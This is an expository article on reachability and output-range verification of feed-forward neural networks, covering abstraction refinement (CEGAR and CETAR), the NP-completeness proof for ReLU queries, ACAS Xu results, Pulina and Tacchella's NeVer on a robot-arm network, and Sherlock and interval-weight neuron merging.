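# Reachability and output-range analysis of feed-forward neural networks by abstraction and refinement

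## The questions asked of a network and what an over-approximation can answer

Reachability analysis of a neural network works out which outputs the network can produce when its inputs range over a given set. Output-range analysis is narrower and finds the smallest and largest values that one output can take. Both belong to formal verification, the part of computer science that tries to prove statements about a system for every input it may receive. Testing cannot prove such statements here because the inputs are real numbers, so any set of tests leaves infinitely many inputs untried, some of which may produce a dangerous output.

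Most methods in this field replace the network with a simpler object whose possible outputs include all of the network's. If the object's outputs all stay inside the safe range, so do the network's. If some fall outside it, the network may still be safe, so the analyst makes the object more precise and tries again. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published the first algorithm for verifying networks in 2010, according to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska, Pulina and Tacchella, 2018).

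### A network, layer by layer

A feed-forward network computes its layers once, in order, from input to output, with no loops. Write V₁ for the vector of inputs. Each hidden layer multiplies the vector before it by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function σ to every entry:

Vᵢ = σ(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

The output layer does the same without the activation. Each entry of Vᵢ is the value of one neuron. Once training has set the weights and biases, the network is a fixed function N from input vectors to output vectors, and verification concerns only this function.

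Two activation functions matter below. The ReLU, max(0, z), leaves a positive number unchanged (the neuron is then active) and turns a negative one into 0 (inactive). The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is a smooth S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. A ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so linear programming, the standard way to optimise a linear function under linear constraints, can treat each piece exactly. The logistic curve has no straight piece, so a method built on linear constraints has to approximate it.

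A very small ReLU network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b)

For a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, the hidden values are 0.8 and 0, and y = 0.8. In general, if a is at least b, then y = b + (a − b) = a. If a is smaller than b, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = b. So the network computes max(a, b), and its outputs fill the interval from 0 to 1.

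### Three questions and how one answers another

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, write a verification query as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the network, P is a condition on inputs and Q is a condition on outputs. The query is satisfiable if some input x satisfies P and N(x) satisfies Q. By convention Q describes the forbidden outputs, so "unsatisfiable" means that no allowed input produces a forbidden output and the property holds. To check the property y ≤ 1.2 on the running example, one sets P to "a and b lie in [0, 1]" and Q to "y > 1.2". Any input that satisfied both conditions would be a counterexample to the property.

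The output range is the pair of extremes, here 0 and 1, while the reachable set is the set of all outputs. For a network with one output and a box of inputs, the range determines the reachable set, because a continuous function on a box takes every value between its extremes. With several outputs, the individual ranges may not determine the reachable set. For example, if a network's outputs are a and 1 − a, each has the range [0, 1], but the reachable set is the diagonal line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which does not contain the point (1, 1).

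The exact reachable set determines both the output range and the answer to a query. The output range is the set's extent along one axis, and answering a query means checking whether the set touches the forbidden region. For a ReLU network whose inputs fill a polytope (a region with flat faces), the reachable set is a union of polytopes. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) notes that testing whether such a union lies inside the allowed outputs requires solving several linear programs.

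An output range settles every query of the form y > c, because the query is satisfiable exactly when the maximum exceeds c. Conversely, such queries can be used to approximate the maximum by bisection. Suppose the maximum in the running example is known only to lie between 0 and 2. The query y > 1 is unsatisfiable, so the maximum is at most 1. The query y > 0.5 is satisfiable, so the maximum lies between 0.5 and 1. Each query halves the interval, and eight queries shrink its width below 0.01.

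Describing the reachable set takes more work than finding output ranges. The maximum of a weighted sum of the outputs defines a flat boundary that the reachable set cannot cross. Many such boundaries, with different weights, enclose the set in a convex region, but they cannot show dents or holes in it. To find those, one can divide the output space into small boxes and check whether the network can produce an output in each box.

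Adding a few neurons puts many other properties in the form y > c. For the condition "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃", Elboher and colleagues add neurons t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃). The sum t₁ + t₂ is positive exactly when at least one of the inequalities holds, so the query becomes t₁ + t₂ > 0.

### What an exact answer costs

Exact analysis is easy on the running example. The neuron ReLU(b) is always active because b is never negative, while ReLU(a − b) is active when a ≥ b and inactive otherwise. This leaves two cases, each a linear program, and the maximum of y is 1 in both.

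The problem is hard because a network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Many of these combinations are contradictory, and a good solver discards large groups of combinations at once. But there is reason to expect that no method is fast on every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that the ReLU verification query is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

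Their argument turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a query about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables, some of them negated, and the problem is whether some assignment makes at least one entry in every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x negates x, and

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if any of the three entries q is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Add up this expression over n clauses, and the total reaches n exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can equal n would decide 3-SAT quickly as well.

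Network inputs are real numbers, so a variable can take the value ½. If every variable does, every clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as true, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues added a gadget to each input, meant to force it close to 0 or 1. The gadget computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, and the query requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that this does not work, because every x between 0 and 1 passes. At x = 2ε, for example, the gadget outputs 0. Their replacement, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

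Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which was meant to show that solutions are quick to check. Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran the network on it, but they didn't show that a short enough input exists, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece each neuron uses. This leaves an ordinary linear program, for which standard results guarantee a solution of bounded length if there is any solution, so the theorem still holds.

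The repaired theorem also holds for restricted networks. Sälzer and Lange show that the query stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed negative value, or one fixed positive value. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, since a polynomial-time algorithm exists for networks with any number of inputs if the number of ReLU neurons is below some fixed limit.

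### ACAS Xu

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and researchers have long used the ACAS Xu networks to find out how hard the problem is in practice. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its decisions in a lookup table of over 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, and then explored neural networks as a replacement. The resulting 45 networks fit in less than 3 MB.

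Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons follow. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system chooses the advisory with the *lowest* score. The previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds) determine which of the 45 networks runs.

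One property from Katz and colleagues is a threshold query. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, and one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, the score for clear of conflict should be at most 1,500. Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear programs to ReLUs and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when necessary. It proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs needed 1.5 million case splits, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. They still took 394,517 seconds in total, an average of about 2.7 hours each, which is a lot of computing for networks this small.

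When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, one of the networks should advise either weak left again or clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input for which it advises neither, so this property does not hold. The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had already shown.

### Intervals on the running example

The cheapest alternative to exact analysis is to carry an interval through the network in place of a number. Start with a and b in [0, 1]:

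- ReLU(b) lies in [0, 1].
- a − b lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(a − b) lies in [0, 1].
- y, the sum of the two, lies in [0, 2].

Interval arithmetic takes one pass through the network, with no case splits. The result is correct because y never leaves [0, 2], but the upper end is twice the true maximum. For y to reach 2, both neurons would have to output 1 together. That requires b = 1 and a − b = 1, so a = 2, but a is at most 1. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as if they varied independently, although a large b pushes one up and the other down.

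The interval [0, 2] is an over-approximation of the reachable set, meaning that it contains every true output and possibly other values. It proves y ≤ 2.5. It does not prove y ≤ 1.2, which is true because the maximum output is 1, or refute y ≤ 0.9, which is false because the input a = 1, b = 0 violates it. The interval extends beyond both thresholds, so it can't be used to tell the true property from the false one. Some shapes are tighter than boxes, such as the triangle relaxation of a ReLU, which a later section covers.

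An over-approximation can also take the form of a second network. In the running example, delete the connection that carries −b into the second neuron. What remains is the abstract network

ȳ = ReLU(b) + ReLU(a) = a + b

Since b is never negative, removing −b can only raise the output, so ȳ ≥ y for every allowed input. This makes the substitution safe, because if ȳ ≤ c everywhere, then y ≤ c too. The converse does not hold. At a = b = 1, the abstract network outputs 2, which exceeds the bound of 1.2, but the concrete network (the one being verified) outputs only 1. Such an input is called a spurious counterexample.

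Whether an abstract network is precise enough depends on the threshold. Elboher and colleagues describe an input on which the concrete network outputs 3 and the abstract one outputs 5. This inaccuracy may be harmless if the threshold is 10, but if the threshold is 4, the input becomes a spurious counterexample. A more precise abstract network that outputs 3.5 on the same input would eliminate that counterexample.

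### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verification method therefore needs three possible verdicts on a property: proved, refuted or unknown. Ideally, a refutation includes an input that anyone can run through the network to confirm the violation.

A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it settles every query, given enough time. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines a complete method as one that never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property really is violated. The second condition rules out a program that reports a violation whenever the over-approximated interval crosses the threshold. Such a program would never return "unknown", but it would wrongly report y ≤ 1.2 as violated.

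Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. All the methods in the survey are sound and always terminate, but they differ on completeness. ExactReach, which computes exact reachable sets, is complete, while MaxSens, which uses interval arithmetic, is not. Even a complete method may not give an answer within a time limit. Reluplex, for example, is complete but timed out four times on the clear-of-conflict property.

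Katz and colleagues prove their procedure sound in exact arithmetic, but their implementation uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. They monitor the accumulated error and correct it when it grows too large, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### Refinement guided by counterexamples

An "unknown" from an over-approximation need not be the end, because a spurious counterexample carries information about where the approximation is too loose. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, uses it in a loop:

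1. Build an abstract network (or other over-approximation) of the concrete one.
2. Check the property on the abstract network. If it holds there, it holds on the concrete network: proved.
3. Otherwise take the counterexample and run the concrete network on it. If the violation is real: refuted.
4. If the counterexample is spurious, refine the abstract network, using the counterexample to choose where, and go back to step 2.

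The loop comes from model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software with finitely many states. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues presented it in 2000 in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, and credited earlier work by Kurshan with the use of counterexamples to refine a model. Their example is a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow, and the property to prove is that it always returns to red. Merging green and yellow into one state, "go", produces a model with a step from "go" to "go", which corresponds to the real light's change from green to yellow. The merged model can repeat this step forever and never turn red. This counterexample is spurious because the real light cannot behave that way, and splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes it.

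Clarke and colleagues also tried the method on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches, which two existing model checkers had failed to handle. Their program simplified 144 variables, went through three refinements, and found a subtle error in the design. They prove that finding the coarsest refinement that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard, so they use a heuristic.

On the running example, the abstract network a + b produces the counterexample a = b = 1. If the property is y ≤ 0.9, step 3 confirms a real violation, because the concrete network outputs 1 there. If the property is y ≤ 1.2, the counterexample is spurious and the abstract network needs refining. One way to refine it is to cut the range of b into k equal slices and replace −b in each slice by the largest value it takes there. On the slice from i/k to (i + 1)/k, the abstract output is then at most (i + 1)/k + 1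 − i/k, which is 1 + 1/k. Halving every slice in each round lowers the bound from 2 to 1.5, 1.25 and then 1.125, so the third round proves the property because 1.125 is below 1.2.

Such a loop may never end. The property y ≤ 1 is also true, but slicing alone never proves it because the bound 1 + 1/k stays above 1 for every k. Elboher and colleagues avoid endless refinement by building their abstract networks from merged neurons of the concrete network. Each refinement undoes part of a merge, so finitely many refinements restore the original network. No counterexample can then be spurious, and the loop terminates, provided that the verifier it calls in step 2 does.

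## A robot-arm network checked with adjustable interval boxes (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010)

Slicing the range of an input, as in the running example, can tighten an interval bound. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) presents NeVer (for "neural networks verifier"), the first refinement-based verifier for neural networks, which slices the activation function instead. NeVer encloses the logistic curve in a row of boxes, checks the network with the boxes in place of the curve, and makes the boxes smaller if the check fails.

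Some researchers date the field from a 2001 paper by Zakrzewski. In their survey, Leofante and colleagues reply that Zakrzewski analysed the accuracy of a network mathematically but did not consider verification by algorithm. Pulina and Tacchella are two of the survey's four authors, so this is partly their own account of who came first.

### The arm and its network

The PUMA 500 is an industrial robot arm with six rotating joints. The joint angles determine where the tip of the arm is, and Pulina and Tacchella trained a network to predict one coordinate of that position, in metres from the centre of the workspace. They took 141 training examples from a simulator. In all of them the coordinate lay between −0.35 and 0.35, the region they considered safe for the arm. They wanted to verify that the network never predicts a position outside this region.

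The network has six inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

zⱼ = aⱼ₁x₁ + … + aⱼ₆x₆ + bⱼ, for j = 1, 2, 3

N(x) = c₁σ(z₁) + c₂σ(z₂) + c₃σ(z₃) + d

Here σ is the logistic function, and training sets the numbers a, b, c and d.

This was a good network by ordinary standards. To estimate its error, Pulina and Tacchella left out one example at a time, trained on the other 140 and predicted the missing one. The root-mean-square error was 0.024 m and the largest error was 0.123 m. NeVer later found an input that takes the network's output beyond ±0.55, although one would expect from these errors that the outputs would stay within about ±0.47.

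### Boxes around the logistic curve

The logistic function is the only part of this network that a solver for linear constraints cannot handle. The function contains an exponential, and the theories that cover such functions are undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every question in them. Pulina and Tacchella therefore replaced the logistic curve with boxes, which can be described using only linear constraints joined by "and" and "or".

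The size of the boxes follows from the slope of the curve, which is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The two factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when both are ½. The slope is therefore never more than ¼, a value it reaches at z = 0, and over any stretch of length p the curve rises by at most p/4:

0 ≤ σ(z + p) − σ(z) ≤ p/4

The abstraction divides the z-axis at the multiples of p. Between kp and (k + 1)p, the curve rises from σ(kp) by at most p/4, so it stays inside a box of width p and height p/4. For example, if p = 0.5, then z = 0.7 lies between 0.5 and 1. The abstract neuron outputs the interval from σ(0.5) = 0.622 to 0.622 + 0.125 = 0.747, which contains the true value, σ(0.7) = 0.668.

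The curve is nearly flat far from zero, so one long box on each side is enough. The abstract neuron outputs [0, p/4] wherever σ(z) is at most p/4, and [1 − p/4, 1] wherever σ(z) is at least 1 − p/4. For p = 0.5, these boxes cover z below about −1.95 and above about 1.95.

When the input to a neuron is an interval, the output's lower bound comes from the box at the interval's left end, and its upper bound comes from the box at the right end. An interval that stretches from one tail into the other can only produce [0, 1], a case that the published definition omits.

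Many of the boxes are taller than necessary because the height p/4 comes from the steepest point of the curve. Between z = 1.5 and z = 2, the curve rises by only 0.063, but the box is 0.125 tall.

### How the errors add up in the output

The output weights scale the hidden neurons' intervals, and the output layer adds them. A negative weight turns an interval around, so that its lower end contributes to the upper end of the output. For a single input vector, each abstract neuron has an interval of width p/4, and the output interval has width

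(p/4) · (|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃|)

Take some invented numbers: c = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), d = −0.25, and an input for which z = (0.7, −0.3, 1.2). The true output is

0.8 × 0.668 − 0.5 × 0.426 + 0.3 × 0.769 − 0.25 = 0.302

which is inside the safe range. With p = 0.5, the three neurons output [0.622, 0.747], [0.378, 0.503] and [0.731, 0.856]. The largest abstract output combines the upper ends of the first and third intervals with the lower end of the second:

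0.8 × 0.747 − 0.5 × 0.378 + 0.3 × 0.856 − 0.25 = 0.416

The smallest is 0.216, so the width is 0.2, which matches the formula (0.125 × 1.6). The abstract output exceeds 0.35 but the concrete one doesn't, so this input is a spurious counterexample. With p = 0.1 the width would be 0.04. No abstract output for this input could then exceed 0.342, and the counterexample would be gone.

The abstraction is correct because every step keeps the true value inside the interval. The boxes contain the curve, and interval sums and products contain the true sums and products. Pulina and Tacchella call such an over-approximation consistent.

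The width formula covers one input vector at a time. If all allowed inputs go through the network together, each zⱼ is a wide interval, and interval arithmetic again treats the hidden neurons as if they varied independently. Reducing p does not fix this, so one pass of interval arithmetic is not enough and NeVer needs a solver that searches the input space.

### The loop

NeVer starts with p = 0.5 and passes the abstract network to *HySAT*, a solver from the University of Oldenburg that looks for values satisfying arithmetic constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not". Fränzle and colleagues presented its core algorithm in *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure* (2007). The algorithm combines the search techniques of SAT solvers, which decide formulas of true-or-false variables, with interval reasoning about real-valued variables.

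The rounds follow the CEGAR pattern. HySAT's counterexample is a small box of inputs with one interval for each of the six joint angles, and NeVer runs the concrete network on the midpoints of these intervals. If the counterexample is spurious, NeVer divides p by 1.1 and starts again.

HySAT can also handle exponentials directly, so the boxes were not strictly necessary, but Pulina and Tacchella expected that even approximate reasoning about the real functions could take too much computation on realistic networks. Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023) returned to the direct approach in *Verifying Neural Networks with Non-Linear SMT Solvers* and tested how efficiently newer solvers handle such activation functions.

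### Results on the arm

Pulina and Tacchella began with the range ±0.35 and widened it whenever NeVer found a real counterexample. Once NeVer could prove a range, they tried to shrink it. In the table, the number of rounds determines the value of p in the last round.

| Range checked (m) | Verdict | Rounds | p in the last round | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 0.257 | 1.95 |
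| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 0.233 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 0.175 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 0.193 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

The largest output, ignoring sign, therefore lies between 0.55 and 0.575 m. This answer is precise for such a small network, and it took seconds to compute. The result counted against the network, because the range that NeVer could prove was 64% wider than the one Pulina and Tacchella wanted.

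The number of rounds depends on how close the threshold is to the network's true extreme. The coarsest boxes are enough at ±0.6, but at ±0.575, where the margin is at most 0.025 m, the proof needs boxes less than half as wide.

More surprisingly, NeVer took eight rounds to refute ±0.35, although the network's output exceeds that range by at least 0.2 m on some inputs. HySAT may return any input that violates the property on the abstract network, not necessarily the worst one. In the first seven rounds, it returned inputs on which the concrete network was safe.

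### Triggered by counterexamples, not guided by them

In the traffic-light example, the spurious counterexample showed which merged state to split. NeVer uses a spurious counterexample only as a sign that the boxes are too coarse. It then shrinks all the boxes by the same factor, for every hidden neuron and along the whole curve, whichever spurious counterexample it found. Pulina and Tacchella therefore call their method counterexample-*triggered* abstraction refinement, or CETAR, to distinguish it from CEGAR.

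*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses spurious counterexamples to guide refinement for S-shaped activations such as the logistic function. A spurious counterexample assigns an input and an output to every neuron, but some of these outputs differ from what the real activation function would give. For each neuron where it finds such a difference, the method adds a bound made of two line segments that excludes the wrong value.

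Suppose the counterexample assigns the output 0.74 to a neuron with z = 0.7, where the true value is 0.668. The new upper bound must be below 0.74 at z = 0.7 while staying on or above the curve. Neurons with correct values need no new constraint. The user can also stop the refinement before every wrong value has a new bound, since the proof may not require them all.

Another small flaw of uniform shrinking is that a single refinement may loosen the bound at some inputs. Pulina and Tacchella state that a smaller p always produces an interval inside the one for a larger p, but this can fail when boxes begin at multiples of p, because their edges move when p changes. At z = 0.5, the interval for p = 0.5 is [0.622, 0.747]. Dividing p by 1.1 once gives [0.612, 0.725], which is narrower but extends lower. Each interval is still correct, so no false proof can result.

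### When the loop may not stop

If a true property has a positive margin m, small enough boxes will prove it. On any single input, the abstract output can exceed the concrete one by at most (p/4)(|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃|), and once this is less than m, no abstract counterexample can exist. With the invented weights above, the excess is at most 0.4p. If the true maximum were 0.30 and the threshold 0.35, any p below 0.125 would suffice, which requires dividing p by 1.1 fifteen times. A threshold of 0.31 would require p below 0.025, or 32 divisions.

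If the threshold equals the true maximum, the margin is zero and the loop can run forever, as slicing did for y ≤ 1 on the running example. Inside a box, the curve stays below the top, so a neuron with a positive output weight adds some excess however small p is. On the input with the largest output, this excess puts the abstract network's output above the threshold in every round.

The refinement loop isn't guaranteed to terminate when the property is false either. The abstract network also exceeds the threshold on inputs where the concrete output is just below it, and HySAT could keep returning these inputs. In the three unsafe cases in the table, a midpoint was a real violation within 12 rounds.

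### The cost of smaller boxes

A user could avoid most of the rounds by starting with a small p. To measure the drawback of doing so, Pulina and Tacchella took the range ±0.65, which NeVer proves in one round at p = 0.5, and checked it again with smaller boxes.

| p | HySAT time (s) | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 599 | 2,501 |
| 0.05 | 30.26 | 5,273 | 29,322 |
| 0.005 | 96,116 | 50,774 | 443,400 |

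The variables and clauses belong to HySAT's internal encoding of the problem. Each tenfold reduction of p multiplies their numbers by roughly ten, but it multiplies the running time by more than 200 in the first step and more than 3,000 in the second. The last check took about 27 hours and proved nothing more than the first, which took an eighth of a second. It therefore makes sense to start with coarse boxes and refine them only when a check fails.

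These times are also why the method did not spread to larger networks. The arm network has three hidden neurons, while each ACAS Xu network has 300. Leofante and colleagues put the limit of these early methods at some tens of neurons. The Genoa group's later tool, covered in a later section, represents sets of values as "stars" instead of boxes.

### Retraining on spurious counterexamples

NeVer can also try to repair a network by adding spurious counterexamples to its training data. On these inputs, the network's output would leave the safe range if it were computed a little less precisely. Pulina and Tacchella suspected that such inputs are weak spots of the concrete network too, and that training on them would help.

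In their first experiment, Pulina and Tacchella took the first spurious counterexample from the check of the ±0.575 threshold and used the simulator to compute the correct output. The arm's true coordinate was 0.17 m, but the network predicted 0.484 m. This error of 0.314 m is more than twice the largest error found earlier by leaving out examples. The counterexample is spurious only because 0.484 is below the threshold of 0.575.

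They added this input, with its correct answer, to the 141 examples and trained a new network. NeVer proved that its output stays within ±0.4. As a control, they trained ten other networks, each on the 141 examples plus one randomly chosen input and the simulator's answer for it. The tightest ranges NeVer could prove for these went from ±0.47 to ±0.6.

They then repeated the procedure, starting from the enlarged data set. A second spurious counterexample narrowed the provable range to ±0.355, almost the desired ±0.35, while the ten new controls ended with ranges between ±0.4 and ±0.56.

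The counterexample thus beat all ten random inputs in both rounds. If the choice of input made no difference, this would happen about once in 121 attempts (11 × 11). This is good evidence that the choice mattered for this arm and this small network, though Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for the effect.

Retraining can also lose a bound that NeVer had already proved, so each retrained network needs its own proof. In the second set of controls, all ten data sets contained the examples that had produced a network safe within ±0.4, plus just one more correct example. For one of the resulting networks, the best bound NeVer could prove was ±0.56.

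In practice, a simulator may not be available, so the automated version of NeVer labels each spurious counterexample with the network's own output, adds it to the training data and retrains. It also divides p by 1.1, as before. The label is always inside the range being checked, because otherwise the counterexample would be real. Pulina and Tacchella justify using the network's own output by arguing that the trained network should already be a fair approximation of the true function.

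With this version, NeVer proved the ±0.45 bound in three rounds and 3.11 seconds. The original network leaves that range, so the improvement came from retraining and not just from a sharper analysis. Checks of ±0.35, ±0.4 and ±0.425 still ended in real counterexamples. Repair also slowed the checks. The one for ±0.35 took 9.50 seconds instead of 1.95, including 7.31 seconds of training.

Pulina and Tacchella also tried retraining with p fixed at 0.5. NeVer again proved ±0.45, but took 36 rounds and 59.12 seconds. By then the added examples equaled about a quarter of the original data, and Pulina and Tacchella saw a high risk of overfitting, where a network matches its training examples closely but predicts poorly elsewhere.

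In the blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, one reader doubted that this kind of repair is practical for networks that take days or weeks to train, since it retrains the network after every spurious counterexample. The arm network took only 0.64 seconds to train. The reader also found the property rather dull, because a line of code after the network could clamp every output to the safe range.

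Clamping would guarantee ±0.35 m without any verification, but it wouldn't make the predictions accurate. On the first spurious counterexample, it would change the prediction from 0.484 m to 0.35 m, which is still 0.18 m from the arm's true position. A proof of the output range doesn't establish accuracy either, since a network that always outputs 0 would pass. Pulina and Tacchella report the provable ranges of their repaired networks but not their prediction errors, so it is unclear whether the repairs made the networks more accurate overall.

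## Output ranges from a smaller network with interval weights (Prabhakar and Afzal, 2019)

Linear constraints can describe a ReLU exactly, without boxes like NeVer's, if an extra variable indicates which of its two linear pieces applies. A solver can then compute the exact output range of a ReLU network, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2019) therefore merges neurons and computes the output range of the resulting smaller network.

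### Exact ranges with one binary variable per neuron

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is linear programming in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. To encode z = ReLU(s), where s is the weighted sum that enters the neuron, take a variable t that must be 0 or 1, and a constant M at least as large as |s| can ever be. Four constraints are enough:

- z ≥ s
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ s + M·t
- z ≤ M·(1 − t)

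If t = 0, the neuron is active. The first and third constraints give z = s, and z ≥ 0 then limits the inputs to those with s ≥ 0. If t = 1, the neuron is inactive. The second and fourth constraints give z = 0, and z ≥ s limits the inputs to those with s ≤ 0. With these constraints for every neuron and the constraints on the inputs, the solver maximises and minimises the output to get its exact range.

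In the running example, y = b + z with z = ReLU(a − b), and only z needs a binary variable, t. The two values of t give the two linear programs from the earlier exact analysis.

An M that is too small can produce a false proof. With M = 0.5, for example, neither value of t works for the input a = 1, b = 0, where z should be 1, so the solver would exclude this input. A very large M is safe but slows the solver. MILP solvers typically begin by letting t take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program and gives a first upper bound. In the running example, this bound is 1.5 for M = 1 and 6 for M = 10. With a looser bound, the solver can discard fewer cases early.

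### Sherlock: local search between global checks

Maximising the output in one large MILP can take a long time. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, look for large outputs by a cheaper method and use MILP only to check whether a larger one exists. Their tool, Sherlock, finds an upper bound as follows:

1. Pick an allowed input.
2. Run the network on it and note which neurons are active. The network is linear on the region where this pattern stays the same, so a linear program can find the best input there. Repeat from the new input until the output stops rising. Call the output u.
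3. Ask a MILP solver for any input whose output is at least u + δ, where δ is a small tolerance.
4. If the solver finds one, go back to step 2 from that input. If none exists, report u + δ as the upper bound.

Suppose b is at most 0.6 in the running example, and Sherlock starts at a = 0.1, b = 0.3. The second neuron is inactive there, so y = b, and the linear program raises b to 0.6. A small change in a does not change y at this point, so the local search stops at u = 0.6. With δ = 0.001, the MILP solver searches for an output of at least 0.601 and might return a = 0.7, b = 0.2, where y = 0.7. This input lies in a different linear piece, where y = a, and the next linear program raises a to 1. No input reaches an output of 1.001, so Sherlock reports 1.001.

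The reported bound is safe because no input reaches it, and it is at most δ too high because some input reaches u. The loop always ends, since every round raises the output by at least δ and the output has a maximum. NeVer, by contrast, is not guaranteed to terminate. Sherlock's tolerance leaves some true properties unproved. For example, a bound of 1.001 does not establish y ≤ 1, even when y ≤ 1 is true.

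Dutta and colleagues tested Sherlock with δ = 0.001 and Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver. They generated 100 networks with random weights for each combination of settings and gave each tool 20 minutes per network. Reluplex does not compute ranges, so they ran it repeatedly, narrowing the range by bisection to within 0.01. The table shows how many of the 100 networks each tool solved when the networks had ten inputs and five hidden layers of 50 neurons.

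| Share of non-zero weights | Solved by Sherlock | Solved by Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 32 |
| 20% | 8 | 0 |
| 40% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Many Reluplex runs stopped with an error before the time limit, so the comparison partly reflects that Reluplex is a prototype. Sherlock solved far fewer networks as they became denser, and none at 50% density.

Some larger networks were easier to analyze. Sherlock found the range of a trained network with two inputs and 1,500 hidden neurons in just under ten minutes on a laptop. It also analyzed a classifier of handwritten digits with 350 hidden neurons, where only a block of 5 × 10 pixels in the corner of one image could change. The score for the correct digit, 5, stayed between 9.62 and 13.4, while no other score exceeded 5.71, so no such change can alter the answer. The number of neurons alone therefore does not determine how hard a network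 is to analyze. The number of inputs that vary and the number of non-zero weights probably matter too.

### Merging neurons into one with interval weights

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal divide the neurons of each hidden layer into groups and replace each group with a single neuron. The neurons in a group usually have different weights, so each edge of the merged neuron carries an interval instead of a number. They call the result an interval neural network. Its possible outputs for a given input are all those produced by choosing a number from each interval and running the network with those numbers.

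The interval on an edge depends on the original weights between the two groups it connects. If the source group has n neurons, and the smallest and largest of those weights are w_min and w_max, the merged edge gets the interval

[n · w_min, n · w_max]

The bias of a merged neuron ranges from the smallest to the largest bias in its group and is not multiplied by n. The abstraction does not merge input or output neurons, so the abstract network accepts the same inputs and has the same number of outputs as the concrete one.

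A small example shows why the factor n is needed. One input feeds two hidden neurons, which both feed one output, and every weight is 1. For the input 1, each hidden neuron outputs 1, so the network outputs 2. Merging the two neurons while keeping every weight at 1 gives an output of only 1, which misses the true output of 2. The merged neuron has to contribute as much as the original two did, so its outgoing weight must be 2.

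Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal also work through a case with different weights. Neurons p and q feed neurons r and s in the next layer, and both pairs merge. The weights into r are 7 and 10, and the weights into s are 8 and 11. The weights range from 7 to 11 and the source group has two neurons, so the merged edge gets the interval [2 × 7, 2 × 11] = [14, 22].

### Why the true output is always included

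The soundness proof shows that, for any input, one can choose numbers from the intervals so that every merged neuron outputs the average of the values in its group. Each output neuron is a group of its own, so its average is the true output.

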